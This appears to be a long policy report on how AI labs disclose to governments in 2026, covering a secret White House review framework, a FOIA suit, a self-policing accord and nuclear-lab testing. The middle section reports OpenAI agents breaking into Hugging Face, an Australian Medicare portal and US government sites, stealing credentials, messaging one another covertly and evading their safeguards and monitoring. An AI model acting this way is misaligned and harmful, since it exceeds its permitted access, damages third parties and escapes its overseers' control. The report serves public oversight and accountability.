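On 21 July Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global public affairs, told reporters in Washington that Altman would come the following week to brief the administration and members of Congress on the company's next family of models. Lehane emphasised the models' effect on work. The visit was well timed, since officials had less than two weeks left to finish the framework for reviewing those models.

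*What OpenAI will show the White House this week* (Constantin, 2026) relays an Axios report of what Altman planned to present. The centrepiece was an OpenAI model's disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem that had been open since 1946. OpenAI had announced the result in May, and outside mathematicians had verified the proof. Altman also planned to promote "teams of agentic AI", in which many agents work together on a task. When discussing the model's safety, he was to say that it had repeatedly evaded its own safeguards. By then OpenAI's agents had also broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

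A verified proof is much better evidence than the Einstein briefing that OpenAI staged for Washington in January 2025, because the audience doesn't have to trust the company. But it shows that a model can do original mathematics, which is of little help in judging whether its hacking is a concern or its safeguards work. Officials needed to hear about the failures to judge that, and it isn't known how many Altman described or in how much detail.

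Altman's plans for the visit are better documented than the meetings themselves. The title of a video linked from CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* confirms that he met "key White House advisers". He was also scheduled to meet lawmakers, but the reports written before the visit don't name them. Constantin expected him to push for "speedy approval" of the model, although the government says it doesn't give approval.

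Officials also heard from other companies around the time of Altman's visit, and the companies disagreed about policy. The week before, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, lobbied policymakers for an independent body that would vet models with the industry's help. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who favours open models that anyone can download, met Trump and Lutnick in the week of Altman's visit.

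### A framework for invited companies

The White House finished the framework on time. On 3 August an official told Axios that it was complete and that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Those three had already commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Data Privacy and Security Insider adds that the National Cyber Director's office reportedly sent them the draft and that they submitted joint edits. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the three labs had not yet seen the details. Both accounts may be right if the labs had read a draft but not the final version.

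If the joint edits are real, officials got a single opinion from three companies that had similar reasons to want the reviews short and confidential.

The administration presented the framework at a staff-level meeting on 4 August. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies among those attending. A source told Fortune that only a handful of companies attended (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). Fortune also reported that the companies agreed to the arrangement. According to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, officials told the companies that the text would stay private but that they planned a public event later that month to promote it.

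According to leaked details, the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security. If so, it leaves out open models, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them. Smaller and open-source labs told Fortune they worried that customers would come to prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". A company that missed the meeting would also struggle to decide whether to volunteer, since it couldn't read the framework.

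Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The European Union declined to comment, and the United Kingdom did not reply.

The framework's text was still secret in September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted that neither the administration nor the companies had to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one had taken place. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had signed a letter asking for the framework's release. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was signed by both Public Citizen, a consumer group that usually wants more regulation, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that usually wants less.

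### The review of Astra

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, was the first model the company placed at its "critical" level for hacking, which OpenAI says requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. On 2 September, shortly before the launch, Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed the model. He called the review a "productive process" and stressed that it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it" (Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*).

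Little else is public. Altman didn't say which agency had tested Astra, how long it had the model or what it found. "Critical" is OpenAI's label, and the government hasn't disclosed whether Astra passed the NSA's threshold. For GPT-5.6, the public learned that officials had asked for a limited launch and that CAISI had done the tests. The government told the public less about Astra, although OpenAI rated it the more dangerous model and the government had a finished procedure by then.

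Altman made his remarks at a meeting of G20 technology ministers in North Carolina, where Lutnick interviewed him on stage. Lutnick's department houses CAISI and was using the meeting to promote American AI to foreign governments. This overlap doesn't prove that anyone went easy on Astra, but without published results outsiders have no good way to rule it out.

### What a lawsuit has brought out

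The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, sets out the group's case that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products and which customers get them, without a law from Congress or any outside oversight.

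The first batch of documents, in mid-September, ran to 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that nearly everything was blacked out except the names of two officials, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the chief technology officer Ethan Klein. The two sides then agreed in September on a narrower request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that on 30 October, despite their agreement, the government refused that request as well and withheld all 60 pages it had found.

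To justify the refusal, the government had to list the 30 records it was keeping back, and the list is informative. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes three kinds:

| Record | Pages | Date |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July |
| Draft executive order, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May |
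| 28 messages to labs naming trusted partners cleared for early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September |

The 28 messages are the best evidence so far of how the arrangement works. Labs sent confidential customer lists to the National Cyber Director's office, and officials replied with the names of customers who could have early access to a model. The messages began on 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch and five weeks before the framework existed. Officials chose partners all summer, although no public rules for choosing them have yet appeared. At least for the early stage of a release, this is hard to reconcile with the White House's claim that it neither requires nor grants permission.

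In August a White House official defended keeping the framework private, telling Axios that although some things are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". This suggested the framework was unclassified, but in October the government withheld it partly under the exemption for classified information, and warned that releasing such material could cause "grave damage to national security". The official may have spoken imprecisely, or the government may have classified the framework later, which it can do even after someone has requested it.

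Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal as of 6 November.

### The White House Accord of 29 September

By late September OpenAI had paused training and cancelled a release because of its agents' behaviour, and AI executives had spent weeks publicly warning about catastrophic risks. On 27 September Trump had dinner with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which he had banned from government in February. Two days later he hosted the leaders of Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies at the White House.

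Trump said there was "a lot of commonality in the room", but Huo reported for NPR, in *Trump hosts tech executives as administration doubles down on AI*, that OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a coordinated slowdown in developing the most advanced systems, while Nvidia and Meta opposed one. NPR receives funding from Anthropic.

Six companies signed the resulting White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Trump had decided to replace the word "artificial", which he thought sounded fake. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the companies promised to police themselves. The reported terms include internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", according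 to NDTV Profit.

An outside auditor could eventually be a better source for officials than the company's own staff. But an auditor who reports to a company's board informs the government only if someone passes on the findings, and the reported terms don't require that. The accord therefore adds to companies' oversight of themselves but does little to inform officials about new models.

### Should labs have to tell the government?

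The strongest argument for voluntary dealings between labs and the government is speed. Altman told Axios that when he first testified to Congress in 2023, he expected it to set up a basic framework for advanced AI, and it still hadn't done so three years later. The administration had a working procedure 60 days after the order was signed, and it dealt with GPT-5.6 before the procedure was ready.

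A related advantage is that officials can change the tests or the threshold when a new model makes them obsolete, whereas a number fixed in a statute could be out of date within a year. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the June order "a step in the right direction" and welcomed the fact that it was voluntary, but he worried that it was vague about how the NSA would choose which models to examine.

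Secrecy also has some benefits. A published hacking benchmark would show attackers what the government considers possible, and labs might train their models to do badly on it. Companies may also be more willing to share customer lists if competitors can't get them. But Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that this justifies hiding particular details, not the whole process. The definition of a covered model, for instance, would be of little use to a hacker. It is hard to see what in the seven-page framework could be so sensitive that the government couldn't publish even a redacted version.

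Many critics think the arrangement is voluntary only in name. The administration had already punished one lab for refusing its terms. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, called the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime "with no consistent rules". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called it de facto licensing and predicted that it would be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden. A licensing law would at least have published criteria and a way to appeal, whereas a company that loses out under an informal system may never learn why.

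OpenAI's behaviour partly supports this argument. The company disliked the limited launch but accepted it two weeks after the government took a competitor's models offline, so this was not really a free choice. However, OpenAI had begun its previews before the Fable shutdown, so fear of the same treatment can't explain the whole relationship.

Not all critics of secret licensing want compulsory reporting. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said "We can't have secret, voluntary rules", but the government could change either feature alone. It could publish the framework and leave it voluntary, which would meet most of the coalition's demands, or it could make reporting mandatory and keep the NSA's threshold classified.

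Barnett (2026), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the fullest argument for compulsion in *The Closing Window*, which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development if they later decide they need to. A lab could, for example, train a catastrophically dangerous model before officials know it exists. Restraint would then be much harder, because anyone with a copy can run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train, and nobody knows how to verify that every copy is gone.

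He therefore wants governments to require labs to report their models' capabilities, incidents and chip stocks, and to give employee whistleblowers legal protection. Other options include outside audits, staff interviews, and inspectors who work permanently at the labs, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's do at nuclear power plants.

On this view, the June order gives the government access too late. A lab may ask about a model still in development, but the government's access is tied to a planned release. One of Barnett's main worries is that a lab will keep a model to itself and use it to speed up its own AI research, and nothing in the order would give officials access to that model.

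Compulsory reports would also ease the problem Dye described, because officials could at least ask a lab why its report was missing. They might still struggle to interpret the reports they received, since Barnett concedes that existing tests often miss important capabilities and that scores are hard to translate into levels of risk. He also leaves out details such as which models the duty would cover and what the penalty for not reporting would be.

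OpenAI came to favour some form of mandatory regulation. In July Lehane called for a coherent national standard and, if Congress wouldn't provide one, for states to copy one another's laws. On 9 September the company went further and asked for binding federal rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Its proposals may still be right, but they deserve a close reading because OpenAI had an obvious interest in them. It was already submitting its models for review, so a national rule might change little for it while forcing competitors to do the same, and critics have long suspected that regulation would favour the largest labs.

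The administration answered only in general terms. Within a week Trump had rejected AI guardrails and said the only one needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios. At the White House on 29 September, he said self-regulation was the most appropriate approach. Huo saw little sign that the administration wanted to set and enforce standards.

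## What officials were told after AI agents broke into outside systems, June to October 2026

In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was showing US officials GPT-5.6 before its launch, AI agents that the company was training and testing got into other organisations' computers, including those of an Australian government agency and the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had not intended this. A lab can plan a launch briefing weeks ahead and use it to promote the product, but news of an accident is embarrassing and comes at an inconvenient time.

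Three of the incidents have enough published dates to compare.

| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When officials were told | When the public was told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | Exact date unknown; by 23 July | 21 July |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| US government websites | Summer; exact dates unknown | Unknown; after 20 July | Unknown; "in recent weeks" as of late September | 25 September |

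OpenAI supplied most of the evidence for when it learned of the Hugging Face attack. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), it asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the attack independently, but limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July. Their analysis can't show whom OpenAI told after that.

### Hugging Face: a day's head start at most

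Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, noticed the intrusion itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July, it said that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. It didn't yet know who was responsible. Officials therefore first heard about the attack from Hugging Face, at least four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents had done it.

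OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd behaviour in its research systems. On 20 July, its staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, linked the agents to the break-in there and told Hugging Face. A public statement by OpenAI (2026) on 21 July describes the company's work with Hugging Face, outside security experts and its own safety committee, but mentions no briefing of any government.

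Rozen (2026) reported on 23 July, in *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*, that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed. Her source, an unnamed White House official, did not say when the briefing took place or who gave it. Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment* repeats the claim without adding a date.

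It is therefore unclear whether Kratsios heard before or after the public did. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day, so if it did call Kratsios first, he knew only about a day before the public. He may instead have learned of it from the news and then had his own staff brief him. The reports from that week name no other official whom OpenAI told.

On 31 July, Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, wrote to Sam Altman to request a briefing. In the letter, published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), they worried that OpenAI had failed to detect and stop the attack as it happened. They cited only OpenAI's public posts and news stories about the attack, which suggests that they had no private account of it ten days after the public statement. Altman was due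 to meet lawmakers in Washington that week.

In late August the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI, and other state attorneys general asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. A subpoena is slower than a phone call, but a company can't decline it as it can a briefing request.

OpenAI might have had something to tell officials much earlier. In the technical report that it published on 26 August, OpenAI described several warnings that it had missed:

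- In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving one another messages and going online when they weren't supposed to.
- On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to agents in a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of a software service inside the company. They took it offline, told its maker about the flaw the next day and restarted hacking tests on 7 July.

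OpenAI said that the leaders responsible for handling incidents hadn't grasped the significance of the agents' messages, and conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". These events happened before the agents attacked Hugging Face, so an official who heard about them would have known about two weeks before the attack that OpenAI was having trouble containing its agents.

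### The Medicare portal: an email to a public inbox

An OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved data that wasn't public. The government says the agent saw no personal information. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to 18 July, but OpenAI and other accounts date it to 18 June.

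The best evidence about who knew what comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November, after a senator requested them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to build a timeline. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after the Hugging Face attack prompted a review of past test and training runs. At 2.42 a.m. Australian time on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public.

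Staff at the agency first saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI gave the government a technical briefing on 22 September. Government Services Minister Katy Gallagher said that until then, officials hadn't been confident they knew what the agent had done. Albanese told the public about the breach on 24 September, after a phone call with Altman. The messages show government staff had worried that OpenAI might announce the breach first.

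The wording of the email may have added to the delay. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" and how its model had used it, offered supporting evidence and proposed a briefing for the agency's security teams. That is much like a researcher's ordinary bug report. A security analyst who read it that way would have had no particular reason to call the prime minister's office, even though an American company's AI agent had broken into a government system without anyone asking it to.

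Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to notify the government and had done so in an unacceptable way. But Australian agencies had not detected the intrusion themselves, and the government might never have learned of it without OpenAI's email. Albanese promised an inquiry into why the agencies had missed it.

### The contacts OpenAI already had in Canberra

OpenAI could easily have reached someone more senior. Documents released under Australia's freedom of information law show that it had been dealing with ministers and departments for more than a year:

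- In May 2025 an outside consultant wrote to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet to arrange a meeting for OpenAI's chief strategy officer.
- In August 2025 OpenAI's representative exchanged emails headed "Confidential briefing" with the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026). They concerned publicity for the company's new Australian office.
- The Australian Treasury (2025) prepared for a meeting between the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, and OpenAI on 18 September 2025.
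- The next day Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, was due to discuss AI projects and investment with Gallagher, according to the Department of Finance's *Ministerial Meeting Brief*. A year later Gallagher was the minister responsible for Services Australia.

OpenAI also had a head of policy for Australia, who helped run a workshop on AI tools for public servants, IT Brief Australia reported.

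OpenAI missed an even better opportunity to tell the Australian government about the breach on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman met Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles. OpenAI's security team had known for at least 20 days that the company's agent had broken into a government system, but nobody raised it at the meeting, according to a Guardian Australia story relayed in Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*. The account doesn't establish whether Altman knew and withheld the information or had not been told.

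### What OpenAI told the Australian parliament

Kwon flew to Sydney for a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, which Altman had declined to attend. Kwon opened with an apology and called OpenAI's response "not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said the company had learned that it was better to inform people even when it had only partial information.

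OpenAI may therefore have waited because it wanted more facts. That would be a reasonable motive for a short delay, since a wrong accusation about a government's security could cause needless alarm, but a weak excuse for waiting four weeks. OpenAI could have said on 12 August that it had found signs of a breach and was still investigating. Services Australia could then have closed the hole while the investigation continued.

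A committee member asked why OpenAI hadn't contacted ministers directly. Kwon replied that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach "technical counterparties" (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). His answer explains why policy staff didn't mention the breach in their contacts with officials, since the security team was handling it, but not why OpenAI used a public inbox. Australia's cyber security coordinator and AI Safety Institute were technical contacts too.

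When Kwon was asked whether staff had used AI to write the notification email, he said he didn't think so but would check. Guardian Australia later reported that OpenAI's legal and security teams had used AI for parts of it, and that people had reviewed the final version.

### The US government websites

OpenAI also found odd behaviour on American government sites during its review. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*, relaying the New York Times, describes three incidents. An agent used login details it found online to get public data from the Census Bureau, part of the Commerce Department. Agents also copied public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to an online forum. Another agent tried and failed to hack the Education Department's website, according to Transluce, an AI research lab.

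The New York Times and OpenAI made the incidents public on 25 September. OpenAI said it had notified the agencies in the preceding weeks and that none of the incidents was a breach. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no sign that its agents had reached nonpublic SEC information. The SEC confirmed that it was in contact with OpenAI, and the Commerce Department confirmed that the census data was public.

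OpenAI was still investigating the Education Department incident when the others became public, so it is unclear what it could have told the department. The department said its own checks had found no effect on its systems. The public account of this incident came from outside researchers, and officials who relied on OpenAI alone might have learned of it later or not at all.

OpenAI had notified "dozens" of organisations and expected the review to take months, according to Metz, Stone and Bleiberg in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data*. Altman said the company was prioritising by severity. He also admitted, in CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites*, that it had not been as fast as it would have liked. Two days before the disclosure, he had told the UN Security Council that countries needed accurate and fast reporting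 of failures.

### Not knowing and not telling

OpenAI emailed the Australian government about the Medicare breach 84 days after it happened. For up to 55 of those days OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, and it then knew for at least 29 days before telling the government. OpenAI took about a week to notice the Hugging Face breach and made it public a day later. The dates for the American websites are too vague to show how much of the delay came before OpenAI noticed and how much came after.

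Better monitoring is the main remedy when a lab doesn't know about a break-in. Kwon told the Sydney hearing that OpenAI now watches training models in real time and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in ways they shouldn't. He also said that, the week before the hearing, OpenAI had told the New South Wales state government about another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than 84 days, but it is a single case, described by the company, at a time when Australian politicians were watching the company closely.

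The remedy for a lab not disclosing what it knows is a deadline and an agreed person to call, and OpenAI had neither in Australia. Kwon said the company had been trying to devise a standard for its own voluntary actions and would support mandatory disclosure because it would set clear expectations. The Australian government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

A deadline that starts only when a lab discovers an incident can also have a perverse effect, because a lab that never checks its old test runs has nothing to report. As in Dye's model, officials could infer little from its silence. OpenAI did check, and is now reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, which has brought it months of bad publicity. Anthropic told the Sydney hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no Australian breaches. A law that required labs to search as well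 as report would treat those that search voluntarily and those that don't more equally.

California's existing 15-day rule would probably not have helped Australia. It mainly covers incidents that involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in at a statistics portal hardly fits these criteria, and the report would have gone to officials in California anyway.

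### Did contact before a launch bring earlier news of accidents?

The US government had far closer dealings with OpenAI than Australia did. In late June and early July, the company's experts were in Washington to help CAISI test GPT-5.6. In those same weeks, OpenAI's responders handled the 27 June alert and found on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal service. GPT-5.6 Sol then took part in the Hugging Face attack within days of its public release.

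The published accounts don't show that anyone told CAISI about these warnings. The experts in Washington may not have known about them, since OpenAI's own incident leaders had missed their significance. Testers also had little chance of finding the problem, because the attack came mainly from another model. That model was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so previews under the June executive order would not have covered it.

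OpenAI briefed Kratsios within three days of its discovery, while the email to Services Australia took much longer. But Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement and published its own account, so OpenAI couldn't have kept the matter quiet for long. This may explain the quick briefing better than OpenAI's relationship with the White House does.

The American government websites are a fairer comparison with the Medicare portal, because OpenAI found both sets of incidents in the same review and the websites' owners hadn't raised the alarm first. If "in recent weeks" means late August or September, the American agencies heard at roughly the same time as Australia. That could still reflect some favour, because the American incidents were milder and a company that sorted its notices by severity might have reported them later. But nothing in the public record shows that months of previews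 and calls got Washington an earlier warning.

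## National-laboratory partnerships and lab staff with security clearances

Some conversations about an AI lab's models are legal only between people with security clearances in a government-approved room. For example, if a model explains how to overcome an obstacle in building a nuclear weapon, only someone who already knows the secret can be sure that the explanation is right. That person usually works for the government and could commit a crime by telling the lab's staff whether it is right. Security clearances for the AI lab's staff and partnerships with national laboratories partly solve this problem.

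### What each side can't tell the other

If a tester asks a model about a difficult step in nuclear weapon design and gets three different answers, the AI lab's staff can compare them with textbooks but may find all three plausible. A weapons scientist at Los Alamos might see at once that the second would work, but telling an uncleared employee would reveal a nuclear secret. The question can be secret too, because it reveals where the difficulty lies, so the scientist can't type it into an ordinary chatbot.

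Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, unless the government has declassified it. Most other government information is secret only if an official decides that it should be. CITP Blog's *AI “Born Secret”?* considers how the Act might apply to AI. It describes how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information, and the government then classified his work. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's correct answer about weapon design could be a state secret, although the courts have never settled how far the rule applies to private citizens.

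Cybersecurity raises a similar problem. If a model finds a flaw in a widely used router, the lab can test whether the flaw is real. But it may not know that a foreign intelligence service is already using the flaw against American ports, which would make the repair much more urgent. An official who does know can ask the lab to hurry but can't explain why.

### How someone gets a clearance

A company can't apply for a clearance just because it would find one useful. The usual American process has five steps:

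1. A government agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, sponsors the company for work that requires secret information.
2. The government investigates the company, including whether foreign investors could influence it, and vets its most senior managers. If all goes well, the company gets a facility clearance.
3. The company nominates the employees who need access. Each fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. Investigators check the answers and may interview former colleagues and neighbours, which often takes months.
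4. The employee signs a lifelong secrecy agreement and gets access only to what the job requires. Under this "need to know" rule, someone with a Top Secret clearance can't read every Top Secret document.
5. The employee works in approved rooms, leaving any phone outside, and on computers cut off from the public internet. A company without such a room has to send its staff to the agency's.

The Energy Department runs its own clearance system for nuclear secrets. Its highest clearance, Q, covers weapon design. The United Kingdom also requires a sponsor, so people and companies can't apply for vetting on their own.

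Applicants for a US security clearance normally have to be citizens, which excludes many researchers at the labs. An employee can also lose access when a contract ends, without having done anything wrong, and the government can end a company's facility clearance if no contract requires it any more.

A cleared employee who learns of a planned attack can suggest that colleagues add a test but can't tell them why. The colleagues then have to decide how much time to spend on a warning they can't check, from a government that may have its own reasons for giving it. Officials are usually in this position with claims made by labs.

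Another limit is that outsiders can't use the presence of cleared staff to check whether the bans in OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon are working. The company said it had kept its bans on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that "cleared OpenAI personnel are in the loop", according to mitú's *The United States government is mad that Anthropic won’t let them use*. Those employees may notice if the Pentagon breaks the agreement, and they could tell cleared managers or an inspector general. But if the evidence is classified, they couldn't lawfully tell the public, their uncleared colleagues or most reporters.

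### Testing Claude for nuclear secrets

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's models in April 2024. It tested Claude 3 Sonnet first and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

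Testing Claude in a classified setting meant that NNSA's specialists could ask it what a weapon-builder would need to know and check the answers against classified facts. An ordinary briefing couldn't have shown them how Claude would answer such questions, because Anthropic's staff didn't know which questions to ask or which answers were right.

The results of the National Nuclear Security Administration's (NNSA) tests of Claude are secret. Anthropic's May 2025 technical report on Claude Opus 4 said that NNSA gave even the company only high-level measurements and guidance. Anthropic relied on NNSA's tests for nuclear risks and didn't run its own, so NNSA may know far more than Anthropic about which of Claude's answers on nuclear topics are dangerous.

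Wendin Smith, who headed NNSA's counterterrorism and counterproliferation office, was familiar with the work and spoke publicly about it in November 2024. A month earlier, President Biden had issued a memorandum directing the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI models in classified settings. He also asked the department to report its findings on nuclear risks to the president at least once a year. The department has not published any such report, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests changed any White House decisions.

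The main visible product is a classifier that Anthropic announced in August 2025. It scans conversations with Claude for signs that someone wants help with a nuclear weapon, while trying not to flag conversations about power stations, medicine or policy. NNSA drew up a list of warning signs that was not too secret to share with Anthropic's staff, who used it to build the classifier.

Neither NNSA nor Anthropic could test the classifier on its own real data, because NNSA had to protect secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic instead used examples from NNSA to make up test conversations. NNSA checked whether the classifier labelled them correctly, Anthropic adjusted it, and they repeated the process.

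The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful conversations, labelled the other 5.2% as harmless (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025), and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. It isn't clear whether Anthropic calculated the final figures from conversations it had already used to adjust the classifier. If it did, they probably overstate the classifier's performance.

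The lack of false alarms is weaker evidence than it looks. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, the test used a little over 300 prompts. The published percentages imply that almost three-quarters were harmful, which leaves about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would have roughly a one in eleven chance of flagging none of those 80.

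Small error rates matter because real attempts to build a bomb are rare. Suppose a million people talk to Claude about nuclear subjects and 100 of them want a weapon. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 95 of the 100, along with about 10,000 innocent people. Once Anthropic's classifier was running, it wrongly flagged conversations about news from the Middle East, though a second system identified them as harmless by reviewing several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

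NNSA checked the labels on invented conversations, but nothing published shows that it saw real ones. The agency, which is responsible for preventing nuclear terrorism, may therefore not know how many people ask Claude for help with nuclear weapons. Officials depend on Anthropic to tell them that and how well the classifier works with real users.

Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, who has worked in nuclear safety, doubts the classifier is needed. AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear* reports that she called Anthropic's promise "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never saw nuclear secrets, the classifier has little to protect.

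Phillips's student project counters part of Khlaaf's argument, because he produced something the government wanted to keep secret without having seen any secrets. A model might also combine public facts in a dangerous way. But a paper design is still far from a weapon, which needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium that no chatbot can supply. NNSA's tests could show whether Khlaaf or Anthropic is right about Claude, but the results are secret, so neither can use them to settle the disagreement.

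Anthropic said it would share its approach with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum. Other labs could then benefit from NNSA's knowledge without needing clearances, because the warning signs are in a form that uncleared staff can use. But a company that adopts the classifier wouldn't learn from it whether its own model gives dangerous answers, so NNSA would have to test that model too.

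### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

OpenAI's main partnership with the weapons laboratories focuses on using its models for research. On 30 January 2025, the day Sam Altman briefed politicians near Capitol Hill, the company agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) describes the deal as part of OpenAI's effort to work with the new Trump administration.

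OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* gives a figure of about 15,000 scientists across all the national laboratories. The Venado computer serves researchers at the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Los Alamos said in its own announcement that it would use the models for national security research and move the computer to a classified network.

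By late August the move was complete and OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* adds that Venado was helping with research on how plutonium ages. The United States hasn't conducted a nuclear test explosion since 1992, so it relies on such research to predict whether old weapons would still work.

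A scientist who uses o3 on a real plutonium problem can find out whether it reasons well about a subject that OpenAI's own staff mostly can't discuss. Neither a briefing nor a public science exam can show this. But people who use a model for their work may not record what would worry a counterterrorism official. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025) says the launch was meant to speed up research. No public document requires the scientists to report dangerous answers to CAISI or the White House.

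The partnership also gave the government no early warning about o3. OpenAI had released the model to the public in April 2025, four months before the announcement that it was running on Venado. By the time of the announcement, GPT-5 had been out for three weeks. Putting a model on an isolated network takes time, so the model on a classified network can easily be older than the one on sale.

An earlier project at Los Alamos was closer to a safety test. In July 2024, OpenAI and the laboratory announced that they would study how well GPT-4o could help people carry out practical biology, such as growing cells. This matters for biological weapons because much of the difficulty in making them lies in skills that people usually learn through lab work, and watching a chatbot answer questions is a poor way to judge whether it can help with those skills.

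### The AI Jam and the Genesis Mission

On 28 February 2025, more than 1,000 scientists at nine national laboratories spent the day trying out new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, in what the Energy Department called an AI Jam Session. The scientists brought problems from their own fields and rated the answers. This was a broader test than a briefing that shows a model doing one task well, because people who could spot subtle mistakes asked hundreds of questions the companies hadn't chosen.

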